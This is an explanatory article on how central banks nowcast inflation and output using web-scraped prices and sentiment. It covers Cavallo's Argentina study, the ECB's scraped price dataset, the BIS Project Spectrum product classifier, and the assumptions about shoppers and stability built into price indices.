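# Central-bank nowcasting with web-scraped prices and sentiment: the assumptions about consumers and stability, and how they can mislead policy

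## What a nowcast is and why central banks make one

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure, such as the inflation rate or output growth, for the current month or quarter or the one just ended, made before the official figure exists. The word combines "now" and "forecast". A forecast covers a future period, and central-bank economists usually build theirs on a nowcast. Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues (2012), in *Nowcasting with Daily Data*, point out that economists, unlike weather forecasters, have to estimate present conditions, because many key statistics arrive late and are later revised.

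### Deciding before the figures arrive

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, sets its interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. Three of the 2026 meetings ended one day before the first official estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) was due for the quarter that had just ended. The Fed's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* lists those meetings as ending on 29 April, 29 July and 28 October. The GDP estimates were due on 30 April, 30 July and 29 October, according to the release calendar of the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow*, a running nowcast of GDP growth from one of the Fed's regional banks.

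The same problem arises with prices in December. The consumer price index (CPI) is the official measure of what a basket of household purchases costs, and its change over twelve months is the inflation rate. The Fed's last meeting of 2026 ends on 9 December, one day before the November CPI is due, according to the *Schedule of Releases for the Consumer Price Index* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the index.

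In the euro area the gap can be wider. The European Central Bank (ECB) watches the harmonised index of consumer prices (HICP), the European Union's version of the CPI. According to the ECB's *HICP* data page, a first "flash" estimate comes out around the last working day of the month and the full release around the 17th of the next month. In 2026 the ECB's Governing Council met on 19 March, twelve days before the flash estimate for March came out on the 31st.

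War involving Iran had intensified on 28 February and energy prices had jumped, but the latest official figure for euro area inflation was February's 1.9%. The Central Bank of Ireland has described how its own weekly nowcast of March inflation moved over those weeks. The estimate was 1.88% in the week before the conflict, 2.39% a week later (elsewhere in the same account the Bank gives 2.2% for early March) and 2.62% by 27 March. The flash estimate for March was 2.5% and the final figure was 2.6%. February's rate was therefore 0.7 points too low as a guide to March, and the 2.39% nowcast cut that error by more than half. The 2.62% nowcast came eight days after the Council's meeting, too late to help it. The Bank published the exercise afterwards as a demonstration and does not claim that the Council used it.

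Sometimes an official figure is never published. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, BLS staff could not collect October survey prices, and the agency cancelled that month's CPI. The BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* (2025) moved the November CPI to 18 December, eight days after the Fed's December meeting. The Fed therefore set rates at that meeting without a CPI or an employment report for October or November.

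Official figures may be revised after they are first published. The US statistical authorities publish GDP growth for each quarter three times, roughly a month apart. The estimates for July to September 2026 were scheduled for 29 October, 25 November and 23 December, the last of these two weeks after the Fed's final meeting of the year. The change from one published version to the next is a revision, and the version available on a given date is a data vintage. March inflation in the euro area, for example, was 2.5% in the vintage of 1 April and 2.6% in the vintage of 17 April. The distinction matters most when testing how well a nowcast would have done in the past, because today's figures give the model information that nobody had at the time. The Central Bank of Ireland ran its own back-tests on final figures because old euro area vintages are hard to obtain. It expects this to do little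 harm, since revisions to its series tend to be small.

### What the price index measures

An inflation nowcast estimates what a particular index will show, so the construction of that index matters. Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office, defines the HICP as a consumer price index compiled by a harmonised method, which makes different countries' figures directly comparable. It covers household spending on consumer goods and services, and measures the cost of a fixed basket so that only price changes move the index. Eurostat states that the HICP is mainly a tool for monetary policy and not a cost-of-living index.

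Each category in the basket has an expenditure weight, which is its share of household spending. *Harmonised indices of consumer prices*, a table from Austria's central bank (OeNB), lists these weights for every euro area country as percentages of the spending that the index covers. Statisticians update the weights once a year.

Nowcasts are sensitive to the weights. Suppose households spend 20% of their money on food, 10% on energy and 70% on everything else, and that over a year food prices rise by 3%, energy by 12% and the rest by 1.5%. Inflation is then 0.20 × 3 + 0.10 × 12 + 0.70 × 1.5, or 2.85%. With weights of 8% on energy and 72% on everything else, the same price changes give 2.64%. A nowcaster who measured every price correctly but used these slightly wrong weights would miss by roughly 0.2 percentage points, which is about as large as the Irish model's typical error for overall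 inflation in 2024.

### Why an error about the present matters later

Changes in interest rates take time to affect the economy. Banks pass a change on to new loans fairly quickly, but a household with a fixed-rate mortgage sees no change in its payments until it refinances, and firms finish the investment they have already begun. Prices respond last, and economists usually expect most of the effect to take a year or two. A committee that meets in March can therefore do nothing about March inflation. It has to base its decision on a forecast of inflation a year or more ahead, and that forecast starts from an estimate of the present.

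An error in the estimate of current prices carries into the forecast. Suppose the staff put the March price level 0.4% too low and then predict every later monthly price change correctly. Yearly inflation compares prices with those of twelve months before, so their forecast will be about 0.4 percentage points too low in every month until the following February. The official March figure corrects the starting point within weeks, but by then the committee has voted, and it may not vote again for a month and a half. If the staff also mistake a lasting rise in prices for a passing one, they will get the later monthly changes wrong as well.

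Errors about output have a less direct effect. The Atlanta Fed reports that its final nowcasts, made just before the official release, have missed the first estimate of GDP growth by an average of 0.77 percentage points since 2011. That is an annualised rate, so the error in the level of output is about a fifth of one per cent. Even an error of this size can matter, because economists use the level of output to estimate the output gap, which is how far output is above or below what the economy can sustain without rising inflation, and the gap feeds into the inflation forecast.

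### Who makes them

Several of the Fed's regional banks publish nowcasts. For GDPNow, economists at the Atlanta Fed follow the method of the government's GDP statisticians, estimating 13 components of output and adding them up, with no adjustments by judgement. The New York Fed (2023) uses a different kind of model for its Staff Nowcast of GDP. According to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2023), the bands shown with each estimate should contain the eventual figure with 50% and 68% probability. The two banks sometimes produce different estimates for the same quarter. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting* covers both the CPI and the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Fed uses for its inflation target.

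The Atlanta Fed says that GDPNow is not an official forecast of the bank, its president or the rate-setting committee, and that committee members have a separate projection from the staff of the Fed's Board in Washington. A public nowcast can still influence the discussion around a meeting, but the committee does not set rates simply by following GDPNow.

Europe is more mixed. The Central Bank of Ireland's toolkit covers the whole euro area. The ECB has had a machine-learning model among its tools for preparing rate decisions since the end of 2022, according to Cingari's *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). In Britain, the public can consult *MacroMonitor* (2026), which economists at University College London launched in June 2026. The table below includes it for comparison, though it is an academic project rather than a central bank's.

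| Institution and tool | What it estimates | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Fed, GDPNow | US real GDP growth | Six or seven times a month |
| New York Fed, Staff Nowcast | US GDP growth | Every Friday |
| Cleveland Fed, Inflation Nowcasting | US CPI and PCE inflation | Every business day |
| ECB, machine-learning model, as Cingari describes it | Risks to euro area core inflation (without energy and food) | Several times a quarter |
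| Central Bank of Ireland, inflation toolkit | Euro area HICP inflation | Weekly |
| UCL, MacroMonitor | UK GDP growth and inflation | GDP every Monday; inflation monthly, the day after the official release |

### Assumptions about consumers and about stability

Nowcasters use existing data to estimate a figure that nobody has measured yet. The estimate depends on two kinds of assumptions about the economy.

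One group of assumptions concerns consumers. An economist who measures inflation from prices on shop websites assumes that people pay those prices, or at least that prices in physical shops move in the same way. Strasser, Wieland and Macias (2023), in *E-commerce and Price Setting*, found that in Europe this depends on the sector and the maturity of a country's online market. They stress the importance of how researchers sample online prices. They also found that online prices change more often than shop prices, so a website can show price changes that customers in physical shops have not seen.

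The economist also assumes that households keep buying roughly the same things. Alvarez and Lein (2020), in *Tracking inflation on a daily basis*, dropped that assumption for Switzerland by combining online prices with debit-card records of how spending was shifting. Their daily index moved around the official one in normal times, but fell immediately when the Covid-19 lockdown began. When spending shifts like this, the official figure, which is based on a fixed basket, no longer matches what households are paying for what they now buy. A nowcast may predict the official figure correctly and still mislead a committee that cares about what households are paying.

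The last assumption about consumers is that their spending follows their mood in the usual way. Surveys ask people whether they feel confident, and adding the replies to a model is useful only if this assumption holds. Someone may tell an interviewer that the economy is terrible and still spend as much on holidays as last year.

The other family of assumptions concerns stability. Economists estimate a model on past data, so they have to assume that the relationships in those data still hold. According to *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023), the input series swung so violently during the pandemic that the New York Fed's model became very difficult to estimate. The New York Fed had launched its nowcast in April 2016. It stopped publication in September 2021 and resumed in September 2023 with a version that copes better with volatile data. Failures can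 also be milder, as with the Irish model, whose typical error was 0.13 points in 2025 but 0.55 in 2023. The Bank suggests that the error was larger in 2023 because strong demand was pushing prices up and the model contained no measures of demand.

A second stability assumption is that inflation tends back towards its usual level. Modellers often build this in through their choice of equations without arguing for it. In the Irish model, the common movements behind the data follow an autoregressive process of order one, in which each month's value is a fixed multiple of the previous month's plus something new. If the multiple were 0.8, for example, a one-point shock would shrink to 0.8 after a month and to about 0.26 after six. That may be about right for a passing jump in oil prices. But if firms and workers have begun to expect higher inflation and to set prices and wages accordingly, the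 model will wrongly predict a return to normal.

The two families can fail together. A lockdown changes what people buy and also breaks the relationships that a model learned before it.

### Where scraped prices and text come in

The inputs to most central-bank nowcasts are still fairly conventional. The Central Bank of Ireland uses 47 series, made up of official price indices, surveys, financial-market data and commodity prices. The Irish economists note that the Cleveland Fed relies on daily oil prices as a key input. The Atlanta Fed's *What Is GDPNow?* explains that GDPNow is driven by official releases on spending, construction, trade and inventories. The ECB's machine-learning model uses about 60 indicators of expectations, costs, activity and financial conditions. The stability assumptions therefore apply to every row of the table. The assumption about mood already matters wherever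 a model includes surveys, but the assumptions about online prices and baskets matter only to the extent that a bank uses scraped prices.

The extent of this varies from bank to bank, as it does for indicators that economists draw from news articles or social media. The ECB has done a lot with prices. Gautier and Prades (2025), in *Monitoring food price changes in the euro area in real time*, describe its tool for collecting several thousand supermarket prices online every day, and use it to study the food-price surge of 2022 and 2023. Wieland (2026), in *Catching the repricing wave*, a post on the ECB's blog, returned to daily online supermarket prices this November.

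In the United States, the best-known work of this kind is done outside the central bank. Money and Banking's *What Should the Fed Measure?* (2026) describes a team at Harvard Business School that collects the posted prices of about 350,000 items from five large retailers every day. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, wants newer sources, and the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026) page introduces a task force to find them. But Warsh said in an August speech, *In Our Time* (2026), that his task forces' recommendations will come later and have no bearing on current decisions.

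The ECB's Daily Price Dataset covers 34 million products. Before analysts can nowcast inflation from such data, they must also sort each product into the categories that official statisticians use, according to the *Project Spectrum* page of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

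## Collecting prices from shop websites and sorting them

### Argentina and the Billion Prices Project

One of the first attempts to measure inflation from shop websites came out of a dispute over whether Argentina's government was publishing true figures. Inflation there passed 12% in 2006. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute and fired the people who compiled the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while the inflation people expected in surveys reached 30%.

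While a doctoral student at Harvard, Alberto Cavallo wrote software that visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day and copied the price of everything on sale. The code behind a web page uses tags to mark where a product's name and price appear. Retailers seldom change these tags, so the software could look in the same place each day. In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) reported that the online index more than doubled from October 2007 to March 2011, while the official index for the same kinds of goods rose 35%. Average yearly inflation was 20.14% online and 8.38% in the official data.

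A gap like that could have come from a flaw in online prices, so Cavallo made the same comparison in four other Latin American countries. Yearly inflation averaged 3.00% online and 3.19% officially in Chile, and 27.43% online and 29.38% officially in Venezuela. The online and official measures also matched closely in Colombia. In Brazil their average levels matched, but their timing matched less well.

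Cavallo then checked whether anything in Argentina other than misreported official figures could explain the gap. A second supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, showed much the same inflation as the first. So did an index of 597 products that had at some point been under government price controls, because retailers raised those prices quickly once the controls ended. A basic food basket of 45 goods, matched to the one the government used to measure extreme poverty, rose 91% online and 31% officially. Special web pricing could not plausibly explain the gap either. If prices in the first supermarket's physical shops had followed the official index, its online customers would have been paying about 50% more than its other customers by March 2011.

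Dividing the online inflation rate by three came closest to reproducing the official series. Cavallo suggests that officials left the individual prices alone and altered the total at the end of the calculation, a step few people see.

Later events support the online index. In *Nowcasting Inflation* (2021), a Columbia University seminar transcript, Cavallo recalls that *The Economist* replaced Argentina's official numbers with the online ones in 2012, and that the International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013. After a change of government, the official and online series agreed closely again from about 2017–18. By then Cavallo and Roberto Rigobon had extended the method through the Billion Prices Project, which they began in 2008 and which eventually collected prices from hundreds of retailers in about 60 countries.

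Argentina was an easy case for nowcasting, though, because the gap was almost twelve points a year. The European Central Bank needs to know whether inflation is 2.4% or 2.6%. Even in Chile, the best match, the averages differed by 0.19 points, and in every country the monthly figures matched less well than the yearly ones. Cavallo attributes this to relying on one retailer per country. The Brazilian supermarket raised many prices at once every few months, and the Colombian one held a store-wide sale each quarter that lowered the index for about a week. The match was better where the shop was more typical of the country. Chile's supermarket had 27% of its market, and its prices came from Santiago, which makes up 55% of the national index. Brazil's had 15% of its market, and its prices came from Rio de Janeiro, which makes up 17.3% of the index.

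### What the ECB collects

The ECB's Daily Price Dataset covers many more shops. It grew out of PRISMA, a research network of the EU's central banks that studies how firms set prices. According to the BIS report on Project Spectrum, the ECB looks for retailers with large market shares, in relevant cities, that sell both online and in physical shops. The last condition is meant to keep web prices close to what ordinary customers pay. By December 2025 the dataset held about 60 retailers, including supermarkets, electronics and fashion shops, furniture chains and food-delivery platforms. The ECB consults the retailers beforehand, limits the load on their websites and keeps their names confidential.

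Each record holds the date and time, the price, and anonymous codes for the product and the shop. It also has the product's name, a longer description, the heading under which the retailer lists it and the retailer's sector. One record, for example, is for a 500 ml bottle of olive oil that an Italian-language supermarket site lists under "Dispensa" (pantry), with the producer's style as its description. The records do not show how many units the shop sold. Scanner data from shop tills include both price and quantity, but Osbat, an ECB economist, notes that researchers usually get them years late, whereas yesterday's web prices are available today.

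Some shops show different prices for different postcodes, and Osbat points out that a site can set prices by the customer's type of mobile phone. To account for differences by location, the software simulates purchases in particular towns for the food part of the dataset, as Gautier and Prades describe.

The software collects about 4 million prices a day, and nearly a million new products can be added in a month. The dataset's total of 34 million products counts some more than once, because it lists the same product separately for each retailer and again when a retailer changes its code. If the software records each product once a day, only about 4 million of the 34 million can be on sale at any one time. The rest are mostly products that shops no longer list, or now list under another code.

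Collecting many prices helps because individual prices change by much more than the average does. Gautier and Prades found that, excluding short promotions, about 6% of food prices changed in a typical week between April 2022 and December 2024. Of those changes, 58.5% were increases averaging 12.7% and the rest were cuts averaging 14.3%. These nearly cancel, leaving an average rise of about 0.09% a week. If products changed price independently of one another, the weekly average from a sample of 1,000 would have a random error of about 0.10%, about as large as the average rise itself. With 10,000 products, the error would fall to about 0.03%.

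Prices do not change independently, because a supermarket often reprices much of its range at once. Adding more products from the same chain does not solve this problem. The food data that Gautier and Prades used contain 106,622 products but come from only ten online stores, three each in Germany, France and Spain and one in Italy. Italian food prices therefore came from a single store, as Chile's did in Cavallo's study. About 13% of Spanish food prices changed each week, promotions included, against 8% of German ones. Gautier and Prades say they cannot rule out that such differences reflect the retailers in the sample as well as the countries.

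Collection can also fail when a retailer redesigns its website, because the software may stop finding the prices. Cavallo filled short gaps by repeating the last known price, which assumes that the price did not change. In the year to March 2023, euro area food prices rose by about 1% a month. If the software had lost a supermarket that supplied a third of the food prices, the food index would have been about 0.17% too low after two weeks, and would then have jumped when the prices came back. An analyst who did not know about the gap could mistake the jump for a sudden rise in inflation.

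### What the dataset leaves out

The dataset covers categories that make up about 50% of spending in the euro area's consumer price basket. Energy, rents, telecommunications and cars are missing because shops do not sell them online or because the prices are hard to track. Coverage is best for food and non-alcoholic drinks, where Gautier and Prades could fill 55 of the 60 official categories.

The half of prices that scraping misses can drive a change in inflation. After the energy shock of March 2026, euro area inflation rose by 0.7 points in a month. With an illustrative energy weight of 10%, a 7% jump in energy prices would produce the whole rise. A nowcaster who treated scraped prices as a sample of all prices would have missed this, except where shops had already passed on higher costs. Scraped prices can therefore replace some of the inputs to an inflation nowcast, but fuel and energy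 need a separate source.

Scraped data also miss most corner shops, because few of them have websites. Using the data to measure food inflation therefore means assuming that corner shops change their prices in line with the large food chains. Suppose corner shops take 20% of food spending and raise prices by 6% while the chains raise theirs by 3%. Food inflation is then 3.6%, but the scraped figure is 3%. Since food is close to 20% of household spending, the estimate of overall inflation is 0.12 percentage points too low. Researchers can close this gap in a small country. *Crumbs Make a Loaf* (2026), a study of food prices in Malta, used prices scraped from a network of corner shops and two supermarket chains.

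Even within the categories it covers, a shop's catalogue is a poor guide to what people buy. Suppose a site lists 900 books whose prices are flat and 100 kinds of fish whose prices have risen 10%. The average price rise across products is 1%, but if households spend equal amounts on books and fish, the cost of what they buy has risen 5%. Osbat notes more generally that these data were not drawn as a statistical sample, so they don't support the usual inferences about all prices. Analysts can correct the imbalance between books and fish with official expenditure weights, but they first need to know which products are which.

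### Sorting products into official categories

Eurostat's classification, ECOICOP, groups purchases in levels. Division 01 is food and non-alcoholic drinks, 01.1 is food, 01.1.1 is cereals and 01.1.1.3 is bread and bakery products. Project Spectrum, which the BIS ran with the ECB and Germany's Bundesbank, set out to give every product in the dataset a five-digit code such as 01.1.1.3.

Cavallo did this largely by hand. Supermarkets group similar items on the same web page, and each site had between 300 and 1,000 such pages, so he could sort thousands of products by giving each page an official category. That is much harder with about 60 retailers in several languages. The Spectrum team estimates that a person can label two products a minute, or 4,800 in a working week. At that rate, one person would need about 136 years to label the whole dataset, and keeping up with a million new products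 a month would take nearly 50 people.

As an alternative, the team gave OpenAI's large language model GPT-5 the official handbook of categories and each product's details, and told it to choose a code. With the handbook included, each request was up to 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The team estimated that classifying the whole dataset this way would take more than 200 days and cost over €650,000 at the prices of the time.

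Spectrum's own method uses AI for only one step. The software joins a product's name, description, shop heading and sector into one text, and an OpenAI embedding model turns that text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language, so a new product can be sorted by finding the known products whose lists are closest to its own.

People labelled 30,000 products by category, by hand, to create a reference set with extra examples from the rarer categories. They labelled another 30,000, drawn at random, to test the results.

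The simpler of the two sorting methods, k-nearest neighbours, finds the five reference products closest to the new one and assigns it the category that most of them share. The BIS report gives the example of a product described as "Organic apple juice, 1L bottle, no added sugar". Its five nearest neighbours have German, Dutch and French names. Three are in the category for fruit and vegetable juices, one is under jams and one is under "other food", so the method correctly classifies the product as juice.

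The vote was fairly close. On a scale where 0 means the same direction on the map, the five neighbours lay between 0.461 and 0.491 away, so an apple purée was almost as near as the juices. If one of the juices had been missing from the reference set and the next nearest product had been a second jam, the vote would have been a tie, which the software breaks at random. The method's advantage is that an analyst who doubts a label can look up the five products behind it.

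The other method is a small neural network that learns from the reference set which combinations of the 3,072 numbers go with which category. The team trained it on 85% of the reference products and kept the rest for tuning. The network is more accurate, but an analyst cannot easily trace why a product received its label.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per 1,000 products | Cost per 1,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
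| Five nearest neighbours | 75% | Under 8.1 seconds | About 3 cents |
| Neural network | 80% | Under 6.8 seconds | About 3 cents |
| GPT-5 with the handbook | 86% | About 500 seconds | €22.20 |

Accuracy here is the share of products that received the same five-digit code from the method as from human labellers, with each category weighted by its share of spending. The embedding approach sorted all 34 million products in five days for about €1,500. Because the team can keep the embeddings, it can re-sort everything for about €150 when the reference set improves.

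### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Experts rechecked 250 of the human labels and estimated an error rate of 8–10%. Some mistakes were slips, such as a cleaning product that one person filed under personal hygiene. Others were matters of judgement, such as whether uncooked pasta from a food-delivery service counts as pasta or as a takeaway. The same ambiguity arose when GPT-5 classified cans of soda, and the team had to instruct it to put anything from a delivery platform under takeaway food.

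If 8–10% of the test labels are wrong, a program that made no mistakes would score about 90–92%. GPT-5's 86% is therefore only about 4–6 points below a perfect program's score, and some of the errors counted against the cheaper methods must be labelling mistakes. The sample of 250 is too small to tell exactly how many.

Accuracy also varies widely between categories. Both of the cheaper methods classify more than 90% of furniture and food-delivery items correctly, and over 70% in many clothing and appliance categories, but they do worse on health and housing. An analyst can drop the weak categories, but the remaining ones cover less of the consumer basket. With the nearest-neighbour method, the categories with at least 70% accuracy make up only 36% of the basket, compared with about 50% for the whole dataset. All these figures leave out categories for which the team had no reference products.

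The accuracy for a category such as olive oil is the share of real olive oils that the software recognises, so it does not reflect how many other products end up there by mistake. Suppose a site sells 100 olive oils and 5,000 other foods, and the software recognises 90 of the oils but also classifies 1% of the other foods as olive oil. The category's accuracy is 90%, but 50 of its 140 products, more than a third, are something else. Small categories alongside large ones are the most exposed to this problem.

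### Which mistakes matter

A wrong label does harm only if the product's price moves differently from the prices in the category it is assigned to. The BIS report's examples are clothing and cooking fats. Prices of men's and women's clothes tend to move together, but a bad olive harvest raises the price of olive oil without raising the price of butter.

Two invented examples illustrate the difference. If men's clothes go up by 2% and women's by 3%, and a tenth of the products under men's clothes are really women's, the men's index shows 2.1%. If olive oil goes up by 50% while butter stays flat, and a tenth of the products under butter are olive oil, butter appears to have gone up by 5%. That error would badly mislead anyone studying butter, but with butter at 0.5% of the basket, it adds only 0.025 percentage points to overall inflation.

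How precisely products must be sorted depends on the question. Forteza, Prades and Roca (2025) used scraped prices to study a cut in value-added tax on certain foods in Spain. They compared these foods with foods the cut didn't cover, and found that supermarkets had passed on almost all of the cut after one week. In a study like that, every product sorted into the wrong group makes the comparison less accurate.

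Researchers disagree about how precisely products must be sorted for an inflation nowcast. The BIS report cites work on Austrian food prices by Beer, Ferstl and Graf for the view that sorting by division can be enough, and Spectrum's errors mostly stay within the right division. Cavallo's Venezuelan index also supports this view, since it had no categories and still came within two points of an official rate of 29%. But two points is a large miss for a central bank with a 2% target. Osbat reports that economists who nowcast Polish food inflation from online prices found that careful classification took a lot of work and was still necessary with large volumes of data. Rough sorting is probably good enough when most food prices are rising together, and riskier when a few products account for the movement.

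The categories can change. The official euro area index moved to version 2 of ECOICOP with the January 2026 data (Eiglsperger, Bodnár and colleagues, 2026, *What's new in the HICP?*). Spectrum's report, published the next month, used an earlier version. Re-sorting the products is easy, but people will have to relabel the reference products wherever the categories have changed. New kinds of product also need labels, and the team has begun adding them in batches, starting with 6,000.

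Spectrum has not yet tested whether its labels produce a good inflation figure. The ECB gave the team product descriptions without prices, so the team could not build price indices and compare them with the official ones. The report calls that comparison a priority for the next phase. The BIS project page, last updated on 17 February 2026, lists Spectrum as ongoing and gives no results from such a test. The project has therefore published no estimate of how far an index would differ from official inflation if a fifth of its products were in the wrong category.

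## Building a price index, and what it assumes about shoppers

Once each product has a category, an analyst can turn the scraped prices into an index in two steps. The first combines the products within a category, such as olive oil, into a single price change. Scraped records don't include quantities sold, so every product normally gets equal weight. The second step combines the categories, using the official expenditure weights. Both steps require assumptions about what people buy and what they pay for it.

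### From prices to an index

Analysts usually begin with a matched-model index, which compares the price of the same product in two periods and leaves out any product present in only one. They divide each product's new price by its old price and take the geometric mean of these ratios, which economists call the Jevons index:

Index = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the price ratio for one product and n is the number of matched products. Suppose product A goes from 2.00 to 2.20 and product B stays at 4.00. The ratios are 1.10 and 1.00. Their geometric mean is the square root of 1.10, or 1.049, so the index has risen by 4.9%.

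The third product, C, is a 500 g pack at 3.00, which the shop replaces with a 450 g pack at the same price. If the smaller pack gets a new code, the software finds no match for either pack and the index still rises by 4.9%. If the shop keeps the old code, the software records an unchanged price and the index rises by only 3.2%. An analyst who compares prices per gram gets a ratio of 500/450, or 1.111, for C. The cube root of 1.10 × 1.00 × 1.111 is 1.069, a rise of 6.9%. That figure is closest to the increase shoppers faced, but calculating it requires the analyst to find pack sizes in the product descriptions and work out which new pack replaced which old one.

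Shops add and drop products quickly. Forteza, Prades and Roca (2025), in *Analyzing VAT pass-through in Spain using web-scraped supermarket data and machine learning*, used prices for about 21,000 foods from one Spanish supermarket, but only about 10,000 were available on any given day. They therefore calculated each day's price change from the products available both that day and the day before, then multiplied the daily changes together. A new product enters such a chained index on its second day.

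A chained index still misses any price change between one product and its replacement. Suppose a shop introduces a coat at 100 each autumn, cuts the price to 60 by the end of winter, and replaces it the next autumn with a similar coat at 100. Shoppers pay the same every year, but the matched index falls by 40% each winter and never recovers. The problem is smaller for food than for clothing.

From August 2022, the Spanish index rose by about as much in total as the official food index, but the timing differed. Forteza and colleagues suggest that the official index covers more regions and more kinds of retailer than theirs, which uses prices from a single supermarket.

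### The price on the website and the price in the shop

Cavallo (2017), in *Are Online and Offline Prices Similar?*, tested whether 56 large retailers in ten countries charged the same prices in their shops as on their websites. According to MIT News, he recruited 323 workers to scan prices in the shops, and compared about 38,000 of these prices, for about 24,000 products, with the prices on the same retailers' websites at the same time.

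Online and in-store prices were identical about 72% of the time. Online prices were 1% lower on average, including the identical ones, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Cavallo found the closest match in electronics and clothing and the weakest in drugstores and office-supply shops. He also found no sign that retailers changed their online prices according to a visitor's internet address or browsing habits. The study covers only retailers that sell both online and in stores, so its results can't be assumed to hold for corner shops or online-only sellers.

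A steady difference between online and shop prices does not bias an inflation estimate, but a changing one does. If a website is always 1% cheaper, its prices rise at the same rate as the shop's. Strasser and colleagues used records of household purchases to compare online and in-store prices for groceries and some personal-care goods. In the United Kingdom, towards the end of their sample, people paid about 0.5% more for what they bought online than the same goods cost in shops. Buying their whole basket online would have cost them 1.5% more. In France, where many customers collect their online orders themselves, online prices were lower than shop prices.

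If an online price premium of 1.5% shrank to 0.5% within a year, online inflation would be about one percentage point below shop inflation. Such gaps tend to appear while a country's online market is young. Strasser and colleagues suggest that new online sellers may attract customers with discounts and then end the discounts, which temporarily raises online inflation.

Web prices track the trend in shop prices more reliably than the timing of changes. Cavallo found that online and in-store prices changed about as often and by about as much, but not at the same time. In the French and British purchase records, Strasser and colleagues found a correlation well above 0.6 between online and in-store price changes, and neither came first. Even a correlation of 0.7 would leave about half of the variation in shop-price changes unexplained. This doesn't matter when tracking prices over a year, but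 it does when using web prices alone to estimate this month's figure to the nearest tenth.

How often prices change also depends on the goods. In German records for industrial goods and processed food, 17% of online prices changed in a given month, against 11% in shops, and the online changes were smaller. In Poland, about 28% of food prices changed each month both online and in shops, but online clothing and footwear prices changed more than twice as often as those in shops, mostly because of sales. This seems to conflict with Cavallo's finding that clothing is one of the categories where online and shop prices match best. The results probably differ because he compared each retailer's online prices with its own shop prices, whereas the Polish comparison is between online stores and physical stores in general. Supermarket food is therefore the safest category for using web prices in place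 of shop prices.

### Offers, loyalty cards and quantities

Suppose a chain sells coffee at 5.00 for three weeks and at 3.50 in the fourth. Shoppers buy 40 packs in total in the three ordinary weeks and 60 in the offer week, so they pay 4.10 on average. The next month the chain charges 5.00 throughout. The average price shoppers pay rises by 22%, while the average price on the website rises by 8%. An analyst who removed short promotions from the data would find no change.

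Gautier and Prades filtered out promotions for much of their work on euro area food prices. They treated a change as temporary if the price returned to its old level within three weeks. The filter reduced the share of prices that changed in an average week from 9.8% to 6.0%, so temporary changes made up nearly two fifths of the total. This suits their purpose of studying how retailers adjust regular prices. It would suit a nowcast of French food inflation less well, because the scanner data that France's statistics office, INSEE, has used since 2020 include promotions.

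Loyalty prices cause a similar error when the website shows only the full price. If half of a chain's sales carry a 10% loyalty discount and the chain raises the discount to 15%, customers pay 2.6% less on average, but the scraped price does not change.

Missing data on quantities sold matters most where a few products dominate. For example, one of five kinds of milk might account for 60% of sales. If its price goes up by 10% and the others do not change, the Jevons index rises by 1.9%, because each milk counts for a fifth. The same index weighted by sales would rise by 5.9%. These errors can cancel out across hundreds of categories, but they may not if retailers reprice their best-sellers first.

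### Switching to cheaper products

The geometric mean allows for some switching within a category. An analyst who uses it in effect assumes that shoppers keep spending the same share of their money on each product, and so buy less of whatever gets more expensive. If one of two brands doubles in price, the Jevons index rises by 41%. A household that had split its money equally and kept buying the same quantities would pay 50% more, while one that liked both brands equally could switch and pay nothing extra.

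Between categories, the usual method allows for no switching at all. The Laspeyres index, which most official price indices resemble, weights each category's price change by its share of spending in an earlier period. The Paasche index uses current shares instead. Writing w for a category's share of spending and r for its price ratio, the formulas are:

Laspeyres = sum of (old w × r)

Paasche = 1 ÷ sum of (current w ÷ r)

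Fisher = square root of (Laspeyres × Paasche)

In ordinary times people buy more of what has become relatively cheaper, so the Laspeyres index slightly overstates the rise in the cost of living and the Paasche index understates it. The Fisher index lies between them, so many economists prefer it. But it needs current spending shares, which statistical offices normally publish with a delay.

### When the basket changes suddenly

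Suppose households spend 15% of their money on food, 15% on fuel and 70% on everything else. Food prices rise by 4%, fuel falls by 10% and the rest rises by 0.5%. With these weights the overall change is 0.15 × 4 − 0.15 × 10 + 0.70 × 0.5, or −0.55%.

Then a lockdown begins. People cook at home and drive less, and the shares become 25% for food, 5% for fuel and 70% for the rest. The same price changes now give 0.25 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 + 0.70 × 0.5, or +0.85%. Food's larger share accounts for 0.4 points of the difference, and fuel's smaller share for 1.0. The formulas above give a change of −0.55% for the Laspeyres index, +0.76% for the Paasche index and +0.10% for the Fisher index. An analyst could therefore report falling, rising or nearly stable prices from the same price data, depending on the index used.

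In the spring of 2020, the US CPI still used weights that statisticians had last updated in December 2019, based on spending from 2017 and 2018 (Cavallo, 2020, *Inflation with Covid Consumption Baskets*). Cavallo updated them with data on card payments. His figures for April 2020 show grocery spending up by 12.3%, restaurant and hotel spending down by 61.9% and transport spending down by 70.1%. The card data contained little information on housing, and he assumed that spending on it had not changed.

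*Inflation Measurement in the Era of COVID-19*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that changing the weights in the April figures raised the share of food eaten at home from 7.6% to 11.3%, and yearly inflation from the official 0.35% to 1.06%. Cavallo found that the gap had narrowed by September, to 1.90% against the official 1.41%. He also found inflation above the official rate in 10 of 16 other countries.

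Alvarez and Lein's result for Switzerland is more complicated because they changed the prices as well as the weights. They collected prices for 75,311 products from six online retailers, enough to replace the official prices for about a quarter of the Swiss basket. They took the new weights from debit-card payments. Food and non-alcoholic drinks rose from 10.5% of spending to about 15%, while restaurants and hotels fell from 9.5% to 1.2%.

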